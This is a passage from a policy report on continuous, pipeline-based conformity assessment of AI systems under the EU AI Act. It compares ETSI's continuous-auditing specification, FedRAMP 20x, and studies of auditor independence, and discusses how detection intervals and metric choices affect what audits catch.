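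Nobody reassessed the chatbot after any of the rebuilds. Three times in eight weeks, the company also edited the prompt template, the fixed instructions that accompany each customer's question. Its version control system recorded the edits, but none led to a compliance review. All of this could have happened between two of the company's quarterly audits.

### Why the law may not require a new assessment

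The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that rebuilds its index every week would probably describe this routine in its original documentation, and could then argue that each rebuild was planned.

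Paul and Nandy give a different reason. They argue that the rebuild falls below the threshold because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. But the Act's definition doesn't mention weights. A regulator might also reply that the provider planned the rebuild but not the doubling of errors. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

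The definition is also hard to apply, because someone has to test the chatbot after a rebuild to find out whether the rebuild affected compliance. If the company tests only after substantial modifications, it may never discover that it made one. The Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it after release, but an outsider might not check whether they do until much later.

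### How long a fault goes unnoticed

If a fault arises at a random time, the next check comes half an interval later on average, which is six months for a yearly audit and three and a half days for a weekly test. At 12,000 answers a day, a rise of 3.9 percentage points in the rate of bad answers would mean about 470 more bad answers a day if customers' questions resembled the 500 in the test.

| Interval between checks | Average wait | Extra bad answers in that time |
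|---|---|---|
| A year | 6 months | 85,000 |
| A quarter | 46 days | 21,000 |
| A week | 3.5 days | 1,600 |
| A day | 12 hours | 230 |

The table assumes that the errors rise suddenly and that the first check notices. If each check has only a chance p of noticing, and the checks are T days apart, the formula becomes

```
average wait = T × (1/p − 1/2)
```

A weekly check with a 2% chance of detecting the fault takes 347 days on average to find it, almost twice as long as a yearly audit that is certain to find it. The formula also assumes that each check is independent, but automated tests often aren't, because they repeat the same measurement. A test that measures the fault will probably find it in the first week, while one that measures something else could run for ten years without finding it.

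### Checking after a change

A check that runs whenever the system changes can be faster than any calendar. *Governance-as-Code* watches for five signals:

| Signal | How the software detects it |
|---|---|
| The answers shift | It converts answers to numbers and compares their distribution over a moving 24-hour window |
| The documents change | It compares their hash with the one from the last assessment |
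| The prompt template changes | It reads the version control records |
| An adapter changes | It looks for changes to this small set of extra weights, which adapts a model to a task |
| A new ability appears | It tests for new abilities once a month |

The response depends on how serious the signal is. In the first tier, the software repeats its robustness tests within four hours. In the second, a person also reviews the risks within 48 hours. A new ability belongs to the third tier and leads to a full conformity assessment, even where the law might not require one.

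Comparing the hashes detected the first of the three rebuilds, before most of the damage occurred. But correcting a single spelling mistake would also have changed the hash, and only asking the 500 questions shows whether the answers got worse.

Reviewers' time limits frequent checks more than computer time does. The full set of pre-release tests adds about 45 minutes to the chatbot's pipeline, so running it every week would take about 39 hours a year. But if each weekly rebuild counted as a second-tier signal, someone would have to review the risks 52 times a year, and a reviewer who had found nothing in the first 40 reviews might not do the next one very carefully.

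Some changes also happen outside the company. A recession can make a credit model less accurate even if nobody changes its code or data. The bank needs to regularly measure what happens to its loans to notice this.

### ETSI's method for continuous auditing

ETSI's January 2026 specification, TS 104 008, turns these ideas into a general procedure called continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that dated audits are "no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. The procedure begins with two stages of preparation.

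The first is scoping, in which the provider collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, company policies and customers' demands. If two of them conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and company policy. The result is a document called the conformity specification.

ETSI also requires every source included in this document to yield metrics, directly or through interpretation, and to contain elements that an auditor can check continuously. These conditions make sense for an automated method, but they favour requirements that are easy to measure, such as a rule about response times. A rule that loan officers should feel free to overrule the model is harder to measure this way, although it may matter more.

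In the second stage, operationalisation, the provider turns the requirements into tests. It chooses the qualities to examine, identifies the risks to each one, writes measurable requirements and decides how to measure them. It must also justify every threshold by the system's intended use and specify how often each test runs.

For ETSI's support-ticket assistant, which must not leak personal details, the provider's entries look like this:

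| Stage | What the provider writes down |
|---|---|
| Legal sources | Article 25 of the EU's data protection law and Article 15 of the AI Act |
| Qualities | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Frequency | Weekly, and whenever a new version goes into use |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data, at most 0.5% |
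| Measurement | A language tool that looks for names, and a search for patterns such as phone numbers |

The requirement allows no personal data, but the metric allows up to 0.5%. According to the example, a limit of zero is impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and the engineers documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. An auditor might accept this, but should notice that the limit changes between two rows of the same table.

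Missed leaks are a bigger problem than false alarms. The scan's 0.3% result passes, but if the scan detects only half of all leaks, and every detection is correct, the real rate is 0.6% and the assistant should fail. ETSI requires providers to assess the uncertainty of testing tools that contain AI, but the example gives no estimate of how many names its tool misses.

Once the preparation is complete, the automatic cycle can start:

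1. The software gathers evidence, such as logs and samples of outputs, and takes the measurements.
2. It compares the results with the thresholds and records any failures as findings.
3. It produces a report and updates the system's conformity status.
4. The provider corrects the faults, and the next round of measurements shows whether the corrections worked.

Each cycle needs a trigger. Some triggers are planned, such as a date or a software update, and others are events, such as a sudden drop in performance or a security alarm.

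The choice of reporting period can hide a failure. The assistant's scan runs weekly, but the sample report covers a month. Suppose the scan found personal data in 0.9% of outputs in one week and 0.1% in each of the next three, with the same number of outputs every week. The monthly average would be 0.3%, the figure in the example, and the report would show a pass even though the first week was well over the limit.

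### Granting and revoking a status

The system receives a conformity status when the results meet the thresholds. If they don't, ETSI requires the status to be "either revoked or adjusted". It lists compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant as possible outcomes but gives no general rule for choosing between revocation and adjustment.

A second example shows a failure. A model forecasts demand for an online shop, and the provider checks every day whether recent data still resemble the training data. It uses the population stability index, which adds up a value for each group in the data:

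```
(live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)
```

The bank could use the same index for its loan applicants. Suppose 50% of the people in its training data had low incomes, 30% had middle incomes and 20% had high incomes, and the shares among today's applicants are 30%, 30% and 40%. The three groups contribute 0.10, 0 and 0.14 to the index, for a total of 0.24, which exceeds the limit of 0.20 in ETSI's example.

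The shop's data scored 0.27 after three straight days above the limit. The status in the report changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain the model on recent data. The shop doesn't have to stop using the forecasts in the meantime. That may be reasonable for stock levels, but a faulty credit model could turn down many people in eight days.

The index also misses some kinds of drift. If a recession doubled the default rate but the same mix of people kept applying, the index would be zero, and the bank's model would pass its drift check every morning even though it was out of date.

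### Three paths and a "living certificate"

The specification offers three ways to use the results. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the status. In third-party assessment, the provider gives the report and the evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits a report from either type of assessment and issues or withdraws a certificate.

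The outside body can automate its part as well. The provider opens a secure connection, and the body's software collects new evidence as it arrives. ETSI calls the most automated version a "living certificate", which the certifier's software could renew or revoke using current data. ETSI's specification is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

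If certificates are revoked automatically, a false alarm can cause a system to lose its certificate. Suppose a certificate requires a chatbot to give no more than 25 bad answers to 500 questions (5%), and the certifier draws new questions every week. A chatbot with a steady error rate of 3.2% would fail by chance in about 1.2% of weeks. Over a year, it would have a 46% chance of losing its certificate at least once, although nothing about it had changed. If the certifier waited for two failures in a row, that chance would drop below 1%, but a chatbot whose error rate had risen to 7.1% would usually keep its certificate for one more week.

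The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence and for supplying it continuously. ETSI makes the certification body liable for running the assessment correctly and impartially, according to the certification scheme's decision rules.

It is less clear who is responsible for a badly chosen metric. In the credit-scoring run, the gender control almost certainly compared two groups of men. If the bank had sent that result unaltered and the certifier's software had correctly compared 0.818 with 0.80, each could claim to have done its part. The best argument against the certifier is that the provider's tests needed its approval beforehand. A certifier that approved the gender control without checking which data column it used would struggle to defend itself.

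That acceptance matters a great deal because it is rare. The people with an interest in the system, such as customers and regulators, approve the method at the start and again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the requirements. After each approval, they regularly review the results. The specification doesn't define "significant", which creates the same problem as with substantial modifications. If a weekly index rebuild is significant, they have to approve the method every week, but if it isn't, the tests could stay the same for years while the documents they were written for disappear.

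Frequent checks also miss any risk that a provider accepts instead of reducing, because such a risk "is not part of the assessment". For example, the provider could accept that its support assistant sometimes gives customers the wrong refund amount. No test would then measure refund errors, and the system would keep its status however common they became. ETSI does require a named person with the authority to accept risks, so an auditor would at least know whom to ask about them.

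### A trial on medical images

Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, which came out before the final specification. They applied it to a system that was trained on ROCO, a collection of radiology images, to answer questions about medical images. They took their requirements from part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by IG-NB, an association of German notified bodies.

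The trial is relevant to the AI Act because its questionnaire uses questions that notified bodies themselves consider important. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept for evaluating an AI system against such guidelines. Testing one system against part of a questionnaire can show that the method is workable, but not how many faults it would catch in a hospital over several years, or whether it would catch them before a yearly audit did. Finding that out would take a longer trial in which auditors examined the same system without seeing the automatic results.

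The trial's lead author also helped to develop the method, and his institute "played a key role" in writing the specification, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. But in his slides for a testing conference, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch (2023) acknowledged that turning requirements into metrics can be subjective, that some aspects of quality can't be measured, and that part of the assessment remains manual.

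### When people know the date

Another weakness of dated audits is that the company knows when the auditor is coming. Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides unusually good evidence of how people act when they know the schedule. Many sites measured particles in the air only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good.

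Other explanations are hard to find, because little else in a city follows a six-day cycle. The gap also disappeared when a monitor was retired, and it did not appear around sites that measured every day. Local governments may have contributed to the gap. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

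A bank could do something similar without breaking any rules. If it expected an audit in September, it could put off a risky index rebuild until October, or have staff read 500 chatbot answers a day in August instead of the usual 50. The percentages from air pollution don't apply to AI systems, but the incentive does, and it would be strongest when the bank was close to failing the audit.

One remedy is to keep the yearly audit but hide its date. If the auditor picks a random day in each calendar year, the average time between a new fault and the next audit rises only from six months to seven. The other remedy is daily checks, which Zou's results support, since the sites with daily measurements showed no gap. Daily checks cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, but an extra run of an automated pipeline costs far less than that.

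Frequent monitoring works only if the monitor stays on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for suspicious shutdowns. Local governments run the monitors and forecast pollution, so Mu and colleagues checked whether monitors tended to stop working when those governments forecast high pollution. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A living certificate would therefore have to count a day without data as a failure unless the provider can explain it, the same way it treats a registered run without a result.

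When checks run daily, the bank can't count on a day without one, but it still knows exactly what the software will test. It can therefore prepare for those tests instead of for an audit date.

### The same question every week

The main objection to replacing audits with frequent checks is that the checks miss the same problems every time they run. If no control tests whether the chatbot gives good advice to customers with poor English, running all the controls every hour won't help those customers. An auditor who happened to read a few of their conversations might notice the problem within an afternoon.

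A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why this matters. Suppose a system develops ten faults a year, and the provider repairs each one as soon as somebody finds it. Weekly checks catch seven of the ten at the first attempt but never catch the other three, which they don't measure. A yearly audit has an 80% chance of finding each fault present, so a fault lasts nine months on average before an auditor finds it.

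| Arrangement | Undetected faults at a typical moment |
|---|---|
| Yearly audit alone | 7.5 |
| Weekly checks alone | 3 after one year, 15 after five |
| Weekly checks and a yearly audit | 2.3 |
| Weekly checks and an audit every three years | 6.8 |

Weekly checks alone do better than the yearly audit at first. But the faults they can't measure build up, and after about two and a half years the system has more undetected faults than it would have with audits alone. Combining the two works best. In this example, if the bank kept its weekly checks, it could cut its audits to one every three years and still have slightly fewer undetected faults than with yearly audits alone, but it could not stop the audits altogether. The US government's cloud security programme also pairs frequent automatic checks with outside assessments.

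The model overstates how much repeated audits find, because it gives each audit a fresh 80% chance of finding what the last one missed. An auditor who works through the same checklist every year will also keep missing some problems. The advisory chatbot's quarterly audits, for example, had left eight problems in place. Automated checks can also improve. ETSI requires providers to revise their tests based on earlier results, and incident reports count as evidence, so a customer's complaint could lead to a new control. But somebody has to notice the complaint and connect it to a gap in the tests, and a provider whose system has passed a long series of checks has little reason to look for one.

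The model also gives every fault equal weight, although the ones the checks miss may be the most serious. A slow rise in hallucinations is easy to measure, and a weekly test is the better way to find it. But a gender control that compares the wrong people would pass every week until someone opened the data file and asked what the column meant.

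## What remains for an independent auditor

An employee of the bank could open the data file and ask what the column means. But the same employee may have chosen the column and be under pressure to get the model into service. An assessment's independence depends on who chooses the tests, holds the test data, runs the tests and pays the person judging the results, and a bank that writes its own controls does all four.

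| Question | Answer at the bank | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | The bank sets the metrics and limits | Set an accuracy limit that a model approving everyone would meet |
| Who holds the test data? | The bank stores the loan records | Remove awkward borrowers, or train on the test cases |
| Who runs the tests? | The bank's pipeline | Repeat a test until it passes |
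| Who pays the judge? | The bank pays its staff or an outside firm | Replace a strict judge with a lenient one |

Automation changes none of these answers, because the bank owns the pipeline. Hardware attestation can remove the bank's control over running the tests, but somebody still has to choose them. An outside auditor who receives only the finished file is also in a weak position, because the bank has already made every choice that shaped it.

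Handing all four tasks to outsiders wouldn't necessarily produce a better assessment, because the bank knows its loans and customers, and an outsider might choose tests that miss the real risks. A regulator therefore has to decide which tasks it can leave to the provider and how to check that work.

### How FedRAMP accepts automatic evidence

The main working example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has assessed cloud services for US government agencies since 2011. Each agency then gives its own permission to use a service. On the older path, known as Rev5, a provider describes its security in a plan that often exceeds 800 pages, and an outside assessor examines the service every year. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes this process and its replacement from the perspective of an engineer who led several submissions to the new path.

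That path, FedRAMP 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. It replaces most of the written plan with Key Security Indicators, each of which describes a security outcome. One outcome in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that machines limit inbound and outbound network traffic. The provider decides how to achieve and demonstrate this.

A company that stores documents for a federal agency could use software to read the settings of every firewall, compare them with a list of permitted connections and save the result. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, which contains the 2026 pilot rules, requires checks on machines at least once every seven days at the lower of two security levels and every three days at the higher. Providers must check everything else, such as staff training, at least once every three months.

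If the checking process fails, the provider has to treat the failure as a security weakness. Switching off a check that is about to fail would therefore create a new problem to report, whereas Venturalítica's probes give no alert when they fail.

According to Teuscher, FedRAMP aimed to validate at least 80% of requirements automatically in the first phase and accepted that some checks would remain manual for the time being. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the minimum for the second phase as 70% of the indicators.

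### Auditing the process that makes the evidence

Under the pilot rules, the independent assessor mainly examines how the provider produces its evidence. The assessor has to determine whether the automatic and manual checks are effective, complete and sound, and whether they cover every part of the service that the provider has listed.

For the document service, the assessor might read the firewall script and discover that it covers 180 of the company's 200 firewalls. They might then open a forbidden connection on a test machine to see whether the script reports it. A year of passed checks would not reveal that firewalls were missing or that the script failed to report forbidden connections.

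FedRAMP also forbids assessors from relying on screenshots, copies of settings or other static output. A screenshot shows one machine at one moment, and an employee could have corrected the setting just before taking it. Assessors may use static output only to evaluate the process that produced it, for instance by comparing a screenshot with the live machine.

This approach would have helped with the bank's gender control, because an assessor who read the code and looked up the column it uses would have had good reason to reject the result.

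Financial auditors have long had a similar rule. *AS 1105: Audit Evidence* is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Before auditors use information that a company produced, the standard requires them to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's safeguards for keeping it so. They must also consider whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose.

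An auditor tests accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To check a list of overdue loans for accuracy, the auditor picks loans from the list and looks up the original contracts and payments. To check it for completeness, the auditor starts with the payment records, finds borrowers who are behind and looks for them on the list. Picking more loans from the list would never uncover one the bank had left out.

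An auditor of the bank's model could do the same. The auditor could rerun some of the recorded tests to check accuracy. To check completeness, the auditor could start with the bill for computing time. If the bill shows twenty training runs and the evidence file contains one, the bank has to explain the other nineteen. The bill comes from the cloud company, so the bank can't easily alter it, though it would not show runs on the bank's own computers.

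A process can work as documented even if its goal is too weak. Under the pilot rules, assessors verify that the provider's process consistently produces the documented outcome. If the bank documented an accuracy limit of 0.70, an assessor who did only this could confirm that the software applied the limit correctly, even if that limit was too lenient. FedRAMP reduces the problem by writing the indicators itself and making the final decision. The pilot rules forbid assessors to recommend approval or rejection, which keeps that decision away from a firm the provider has hired.

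FedRAMP was less strict about advice, and let assessors suggest improvements to a provider's checks unless this might compromise their objectivity. For the second phase, it waived the related requirements of A2LA, the body that accredits assessors. Advice can produce better checks, but assessors may later be reluctant to criticise the ones they suggested.

### What happened in the pilot

The first phase of FedRAMP 20x was open to anyone, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025. Reviewers had finished only 13 by the end of September. A government shutdown then stopped their meetings with providers for six weeks. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*, a vendor's guide, reports 12 approvals from this phase.

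FedRAMP blamed the backlog partly on unexpected demand. Its director, Pete Waterman, told the government technology news site MeriTalk, "We didn't have the staff for it", and said too many submissions were not good enough. Providers had been free to design their own evidence, and the results ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". People still had to understand the evidence, even though it was machine-readable.

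The second phase, at the higher security level, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) restricted it to providers that had passed the first phase, certain AI services, and products that agencies especially needed, such as compliance tools. There were 14 qualifying submissions. The first group, limited to three participants, was approved on 6 March, and six more services were approved by 27 April.

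| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security level | Low | Moderate |
| Submissions | 26 | 14 |
| Approvals | 12, by Knox Systems' count | Up to 9 by 27 April 2026 |
| First approvals | Late July 2025 | 6 March 2026 |

FedRAMP's reviews of the two phases don't include an average review time. The first approvals came about two months after submissions opened in the first phase and 108 days after the second phase began. These intervals include providers' preparation time, so they can't show how long a reviewer needs for one package.

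According to the review of the second phase, the work went faster when reviewers had prompt access to the material, a consistent file structure and short explanations of what each piece of evidence was for. It also helped when providers defined exactly what would count as a failure, and when the assessor had already reviewed the code behind the checks. An outside assessor's work can therefore save the regulator time even when most of the evidence is generated automatically.

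Assessors valued the collaboration but were unsure how deeply they had to test. This is a serious gap, because one assessor might read every script while another looked at three and approved the rest, and both could report that they had examined the provider's process.

The participants were also unusually well prepared. Compliance tools were the largest category in the first phase, and Knox Systems notes that their makers already had automated evidence. Teuscher's team needed only one or two full-time engineers for a submission, but it used AI tools and built on earlier audits. A hospital or a small bank would probably find the work harder. Neither phase compared how many security faults automatic checks and traditional audits found in the same services.

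### What the June 2026 rules kept

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the end of the pilot on 25 June and made 20x widely available under the Consolidated Rules for 2026. The old path closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the rules also renamed the Low, Moderate and High security levels to Classes B, C and D, and added a Class A for providers that plan to reach a higher class later.

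FedRAMP still requires both checks at set intervals and outside assessment. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires machine checks at least every seven days for Class B and every three days for Class C on the 20x path, and other checks every three months. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessor to examine every indicator for a Class C service at least once a year.

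| Subject | Pilot rules | June 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Machine checks | Every 7 or 3 days | Every 7 days for Class B, every 3 for Class C |
| Other checks | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
| Outside assessment | Regularly | At least once a year for Class C |
| Screenshots | Not allowed as evidence, except to judge the process behind them | Assessors should not "simply review" them |

A Class C provider runs about 122 rounds of automatic checks for each outside assessment. FedRAMP replaced the static documents and much of the manual evidence collection but kept a yearly assessment, although it had concluded after the first phase that its approach could "replace static yearly manual assessments".

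The pilot rules banned screenshots in a separate requirement, but the softer new wording is a note to the rule that assessors must examine security measures at a technical level, for example by reading code. An assessor who relied on screenshots alone would still break that rule, but one who used a few alongside other evidence probably would not.

FedRAMP's current guidance to assessors distinguishes verification, which checks whether the provider did what it documented, from validation, which checks whether this has the intended effect. For a firewall, the assessor first confirms that the blocking rules exist and then that the firewall blocks traffic. FedRAMP tells assessors to talk to the provider's engineers, test their explanations independently and keep "enough distance to challenge the provider's claims".

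The new rules also require more automated evidence, with at least two automatic methods for each indicator in Class C and four in Class D (FedRAMP, 2026). For the bank's gender control, a second method that used a reliable record of each applicant's sex would probably have produced a different ratio and prompted an investigation, but one that read the same faulty column would have produced the same ratio as the first.

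FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires Class C providers to file daily figures for up to a year. Daily figures would have exposed the bad week that the monthly average hid in the ETSI example. The record must also include the results of the independent assessment, and the assessor must make sure that the provider has not changed their meaning.

FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), written for a May preview of the rules, describes a cut from 60 indicators to 46 that was mostly a reorganisation. FedRAMP turned ten of the 14 removed indicators into ordinary rules and merged the other four into remaining indicators. More than 150 other rules also apply, and FedRAMP expects assessors to examine every relevant one.

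### Does FedRAMP require OSCAL?

*Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes*, a blog post by the compliance company Continuum GRC, states that all providers on both paths must convert their packages to OSCAL, but FedRAMP's documents don't support this.

For the older path, FedRAMP's Notice 0009, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (March 2026), requires comprehensive machine-readable data only for Class D. The lower classes must supply some machine-readable data but can submit most of their material as structured text. FedRAMP promises to define what the files must contain but says it "will not dictate the underlying structure or approach". It names the OSCAL Foundation as a partner that can help providers and invites other organisations to become partners.

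On the 20x path, providers have to supply JSON, a common format for structured data. If FedRAMP has published a template for a document, the JSON file has to match it. The templates are FedRAMP's own, and it describes them as a minimum that providers can extend. A provider could keep its records in OSCAL and convert them, but the rules don't require OSCAL.

FedRAMP is therefore a good precedent for machine-readable evidence, but not for OSCAL in particular. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite the programme's adoption of OSCAL and hope that European regulators will recognise the format. A European regulator that followed FedRAMP's current approach might instead write its own short template and let providers choose their tools.

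Most of the public comments on the proposal expressed deep concern about its complexity, and nearly all commenters asked for more time. FedRAMP then pushed back the expected deadline for existing Class D services to November 2027. It declined to build conversion software, which it said would require a budget at least three to five times as large.

### Firewalls and chatbots

FedRAMP's experience is easiest to apply to the parts of an AI system that resemble a cloud service. A bank could use the same methods to check who has access to its training data or whether its chatbot logs answers. It is harder to apply them to the chatbot's behaviour.

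Software can read all of a firewall's settings, and any connection the firewall allows without the provider's permission is a fault. FedRAMP notes that many modern cloud services can check most of their security measures automatically without relying on samples. But any test of a chatbot's answers is a sample, because nobody can list every question that customers might ask.

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, a test with 500 questions would miss this fault about 95% of the time. At 12,000 answers a day, the chatbot would still give customers dangerous advice about once a day. Even a test with 30,000 questions would have a 5% chance of missing the fault, provided the questions resembled those of real customers.

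Software can also close a forbidden connection and restore the provider's intended setting, but if a credit model treats a group unfairly, the bank may have to collect new data and retrain the model, which can create other faults.

Some security indicators are less clear than a firewall setting. One of FedRAMP's indicators concerns whether executives support the company's security goals, which a program can't determine by reading a configuration file. But even this indicator is narrower than the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, which covers systems from credit scoring to medical imaging.

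FedRAMP approves AI services, and gave some of them priority in the pilot. Approval shows only that a service met FedRAMP's security requirements, so a bank could not use it as proof that a chatbot gives sound financial advice.

### What happens when someone else pays the auditor

FedRAMP publishes a list of recognised assessors, but the provider hires and pays one of them. Most financial audits work this way too, as do assessments by notified bodies, even though EU law requires those bodies to be independent. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who hires and pays the auditor.

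Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, and kept it for the rest.

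The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true share was 59% according to independent measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

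The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without back-checks. It is hard to blame the false reports on incompetence, because auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one.

Pipeline evidence could make such a system cheaper to apply to AI. In Gujarat, engineers had to travel to a plant to measure its chimney emissions again. A second assessor with access to the model, the data and the code could repeat a recorded test of the credit model in minutes. If a bank filed results for 40 controls and five were false, an assessor who repeated the tests for eight controls chosen at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one false result.

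Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder because two competent assessors can disagree about whether 92% is an "appropriate" level of robustness, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. An authority could still assign assessors at random and pay them from a fund that providers finance. It could limit the back-checks to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a test gives the recorded result or whether a column contains what its name suggests.

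The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

### The allegations against Delve

In a 2026 dispute, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). The reports concerned SOC 2, a common type of audit of how service companies protect data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.

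Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. In April, The Tech (2026), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that Delve's founders had called the allegations a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. It also reported that the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve, which one founder described as "parting ways".

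IANS Research treats the accusations as unproven, so the case can't show how common such fraud is. But Delve's defence depends on the auditors. When a customer's evidence began as a template, the report is useful only if an auditor checked that the customer had done what the template described. A customer that lets its software supplier recommend the auditor should find out whether the two have a business relationship.

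The quality of SOC 2 reports also matters to FedRAMP, which accepts a recent report as a basis for Class A certification. Applicants must supply the complete report and verified documents about the auditor's engagement. Independent verification of the Class A package is optional before submission, but FedRAMP requires a recent independent assessment for every higher class.

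## What EU law lets a notified body rely on

FedRAMP writes its own rules, so it could accept automatic checks and reject screenshots. A notified body has less freedom because the AI Act specifies what it must examine. The Act also requires notified bodies to assess fewer systems than the debate about pipeline evidence suggests, and it does not require them to assess the bank's credit model.

### Who assesses which systems

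The conformity assessment route depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For biometrics, it also depends on whether the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.

| System | Who assesses it | Who outside the company reads the evidence | Periodic audits |
|---|---|---|---|
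| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as credit scoring and hiring | The provider | A market surveillance authority, if it investigates | No |
| Biometrics, standards or specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | The authority or the notified body | Only with a notified body |
| Biometrics, otherwise | A notified body | The notified body | Yes |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | The notified body | Yes |
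| AI in products whose law lets the maker self-assess, standards applied for every AI requirement | The manufacturer | A market surveillance authority, if it investigates | No |

The first row covers seven of the eight headings in Annex III. This route is called internal control, and VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists its tasks as internal checks, complete documentation and quality management throughout the system's life. Annex VI of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the bank to verify its own quality management system and examine its own technical documentation. The bank then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to see the evidence before the model goes into use.

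An authority may ask for it later. For a bank, this is normally its existing financial supervisor. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, but left financial institutions' systems with the financial supervisors.

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the supervisor can demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data, and can read the data remotely. It can get the source code only if it needs it and other checks have failed. General EU product law also allows it to inspect without notice, but the AI Act does not require it to visit the bank on a schedule.

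The AI Act requires no periodic outside audit of credit scoring systems, so pipeline evidence has none to replace. The bank may hire an auditor voluntarily, and banking rules may require other audits, but the Act lets the bank assess its own model. Pipeline evidence therefore only has to be better than a self-assessment on paper. The gender control suggests that it can be, because outsiders could trace its error.

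This could change without a new law. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission would have to consider how well self-assessment had worked and whether the notified bodies had enough staff.

### Annex VII, step by step

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the full procedure with a notified body. For example, a company that sells remote face-recognition software and has no harmonised standards to follow applies for two assessments, one of its quality management system and one of the software's technical documentation.

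| Point | What the notified body does | What pipeline evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Assesses the quality management system | Logs of whether staff followed the procedures |
| 4.3 | Examines the documentation, with full access to the data sets where relevant | Hashes that identify the data |
| 4.4 | Asks for more evidence or tests, and runs its own if the provider's do not satisfy it | Scripts it can repeat |
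| 4.5 | Gets access to the model and its parameters if other means have failed | A hash that identifies the model |
| 4.6 | Issues or refuses a certificate, with reasons | Results to cite |
| 4.7 | Assesses changes that could affect compliance | Test results before and after the change |
| 5 | Visits, carries out periodic audits and may run more tests | A record of the time between visits |

Point 4.4 limits reliance on the provider's file the most. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests", as appropriate. A body that noticed the confusion over sex and marital status in the gender control would have to ask for a better test or run one itself, even though the software had marked the result as a pass.

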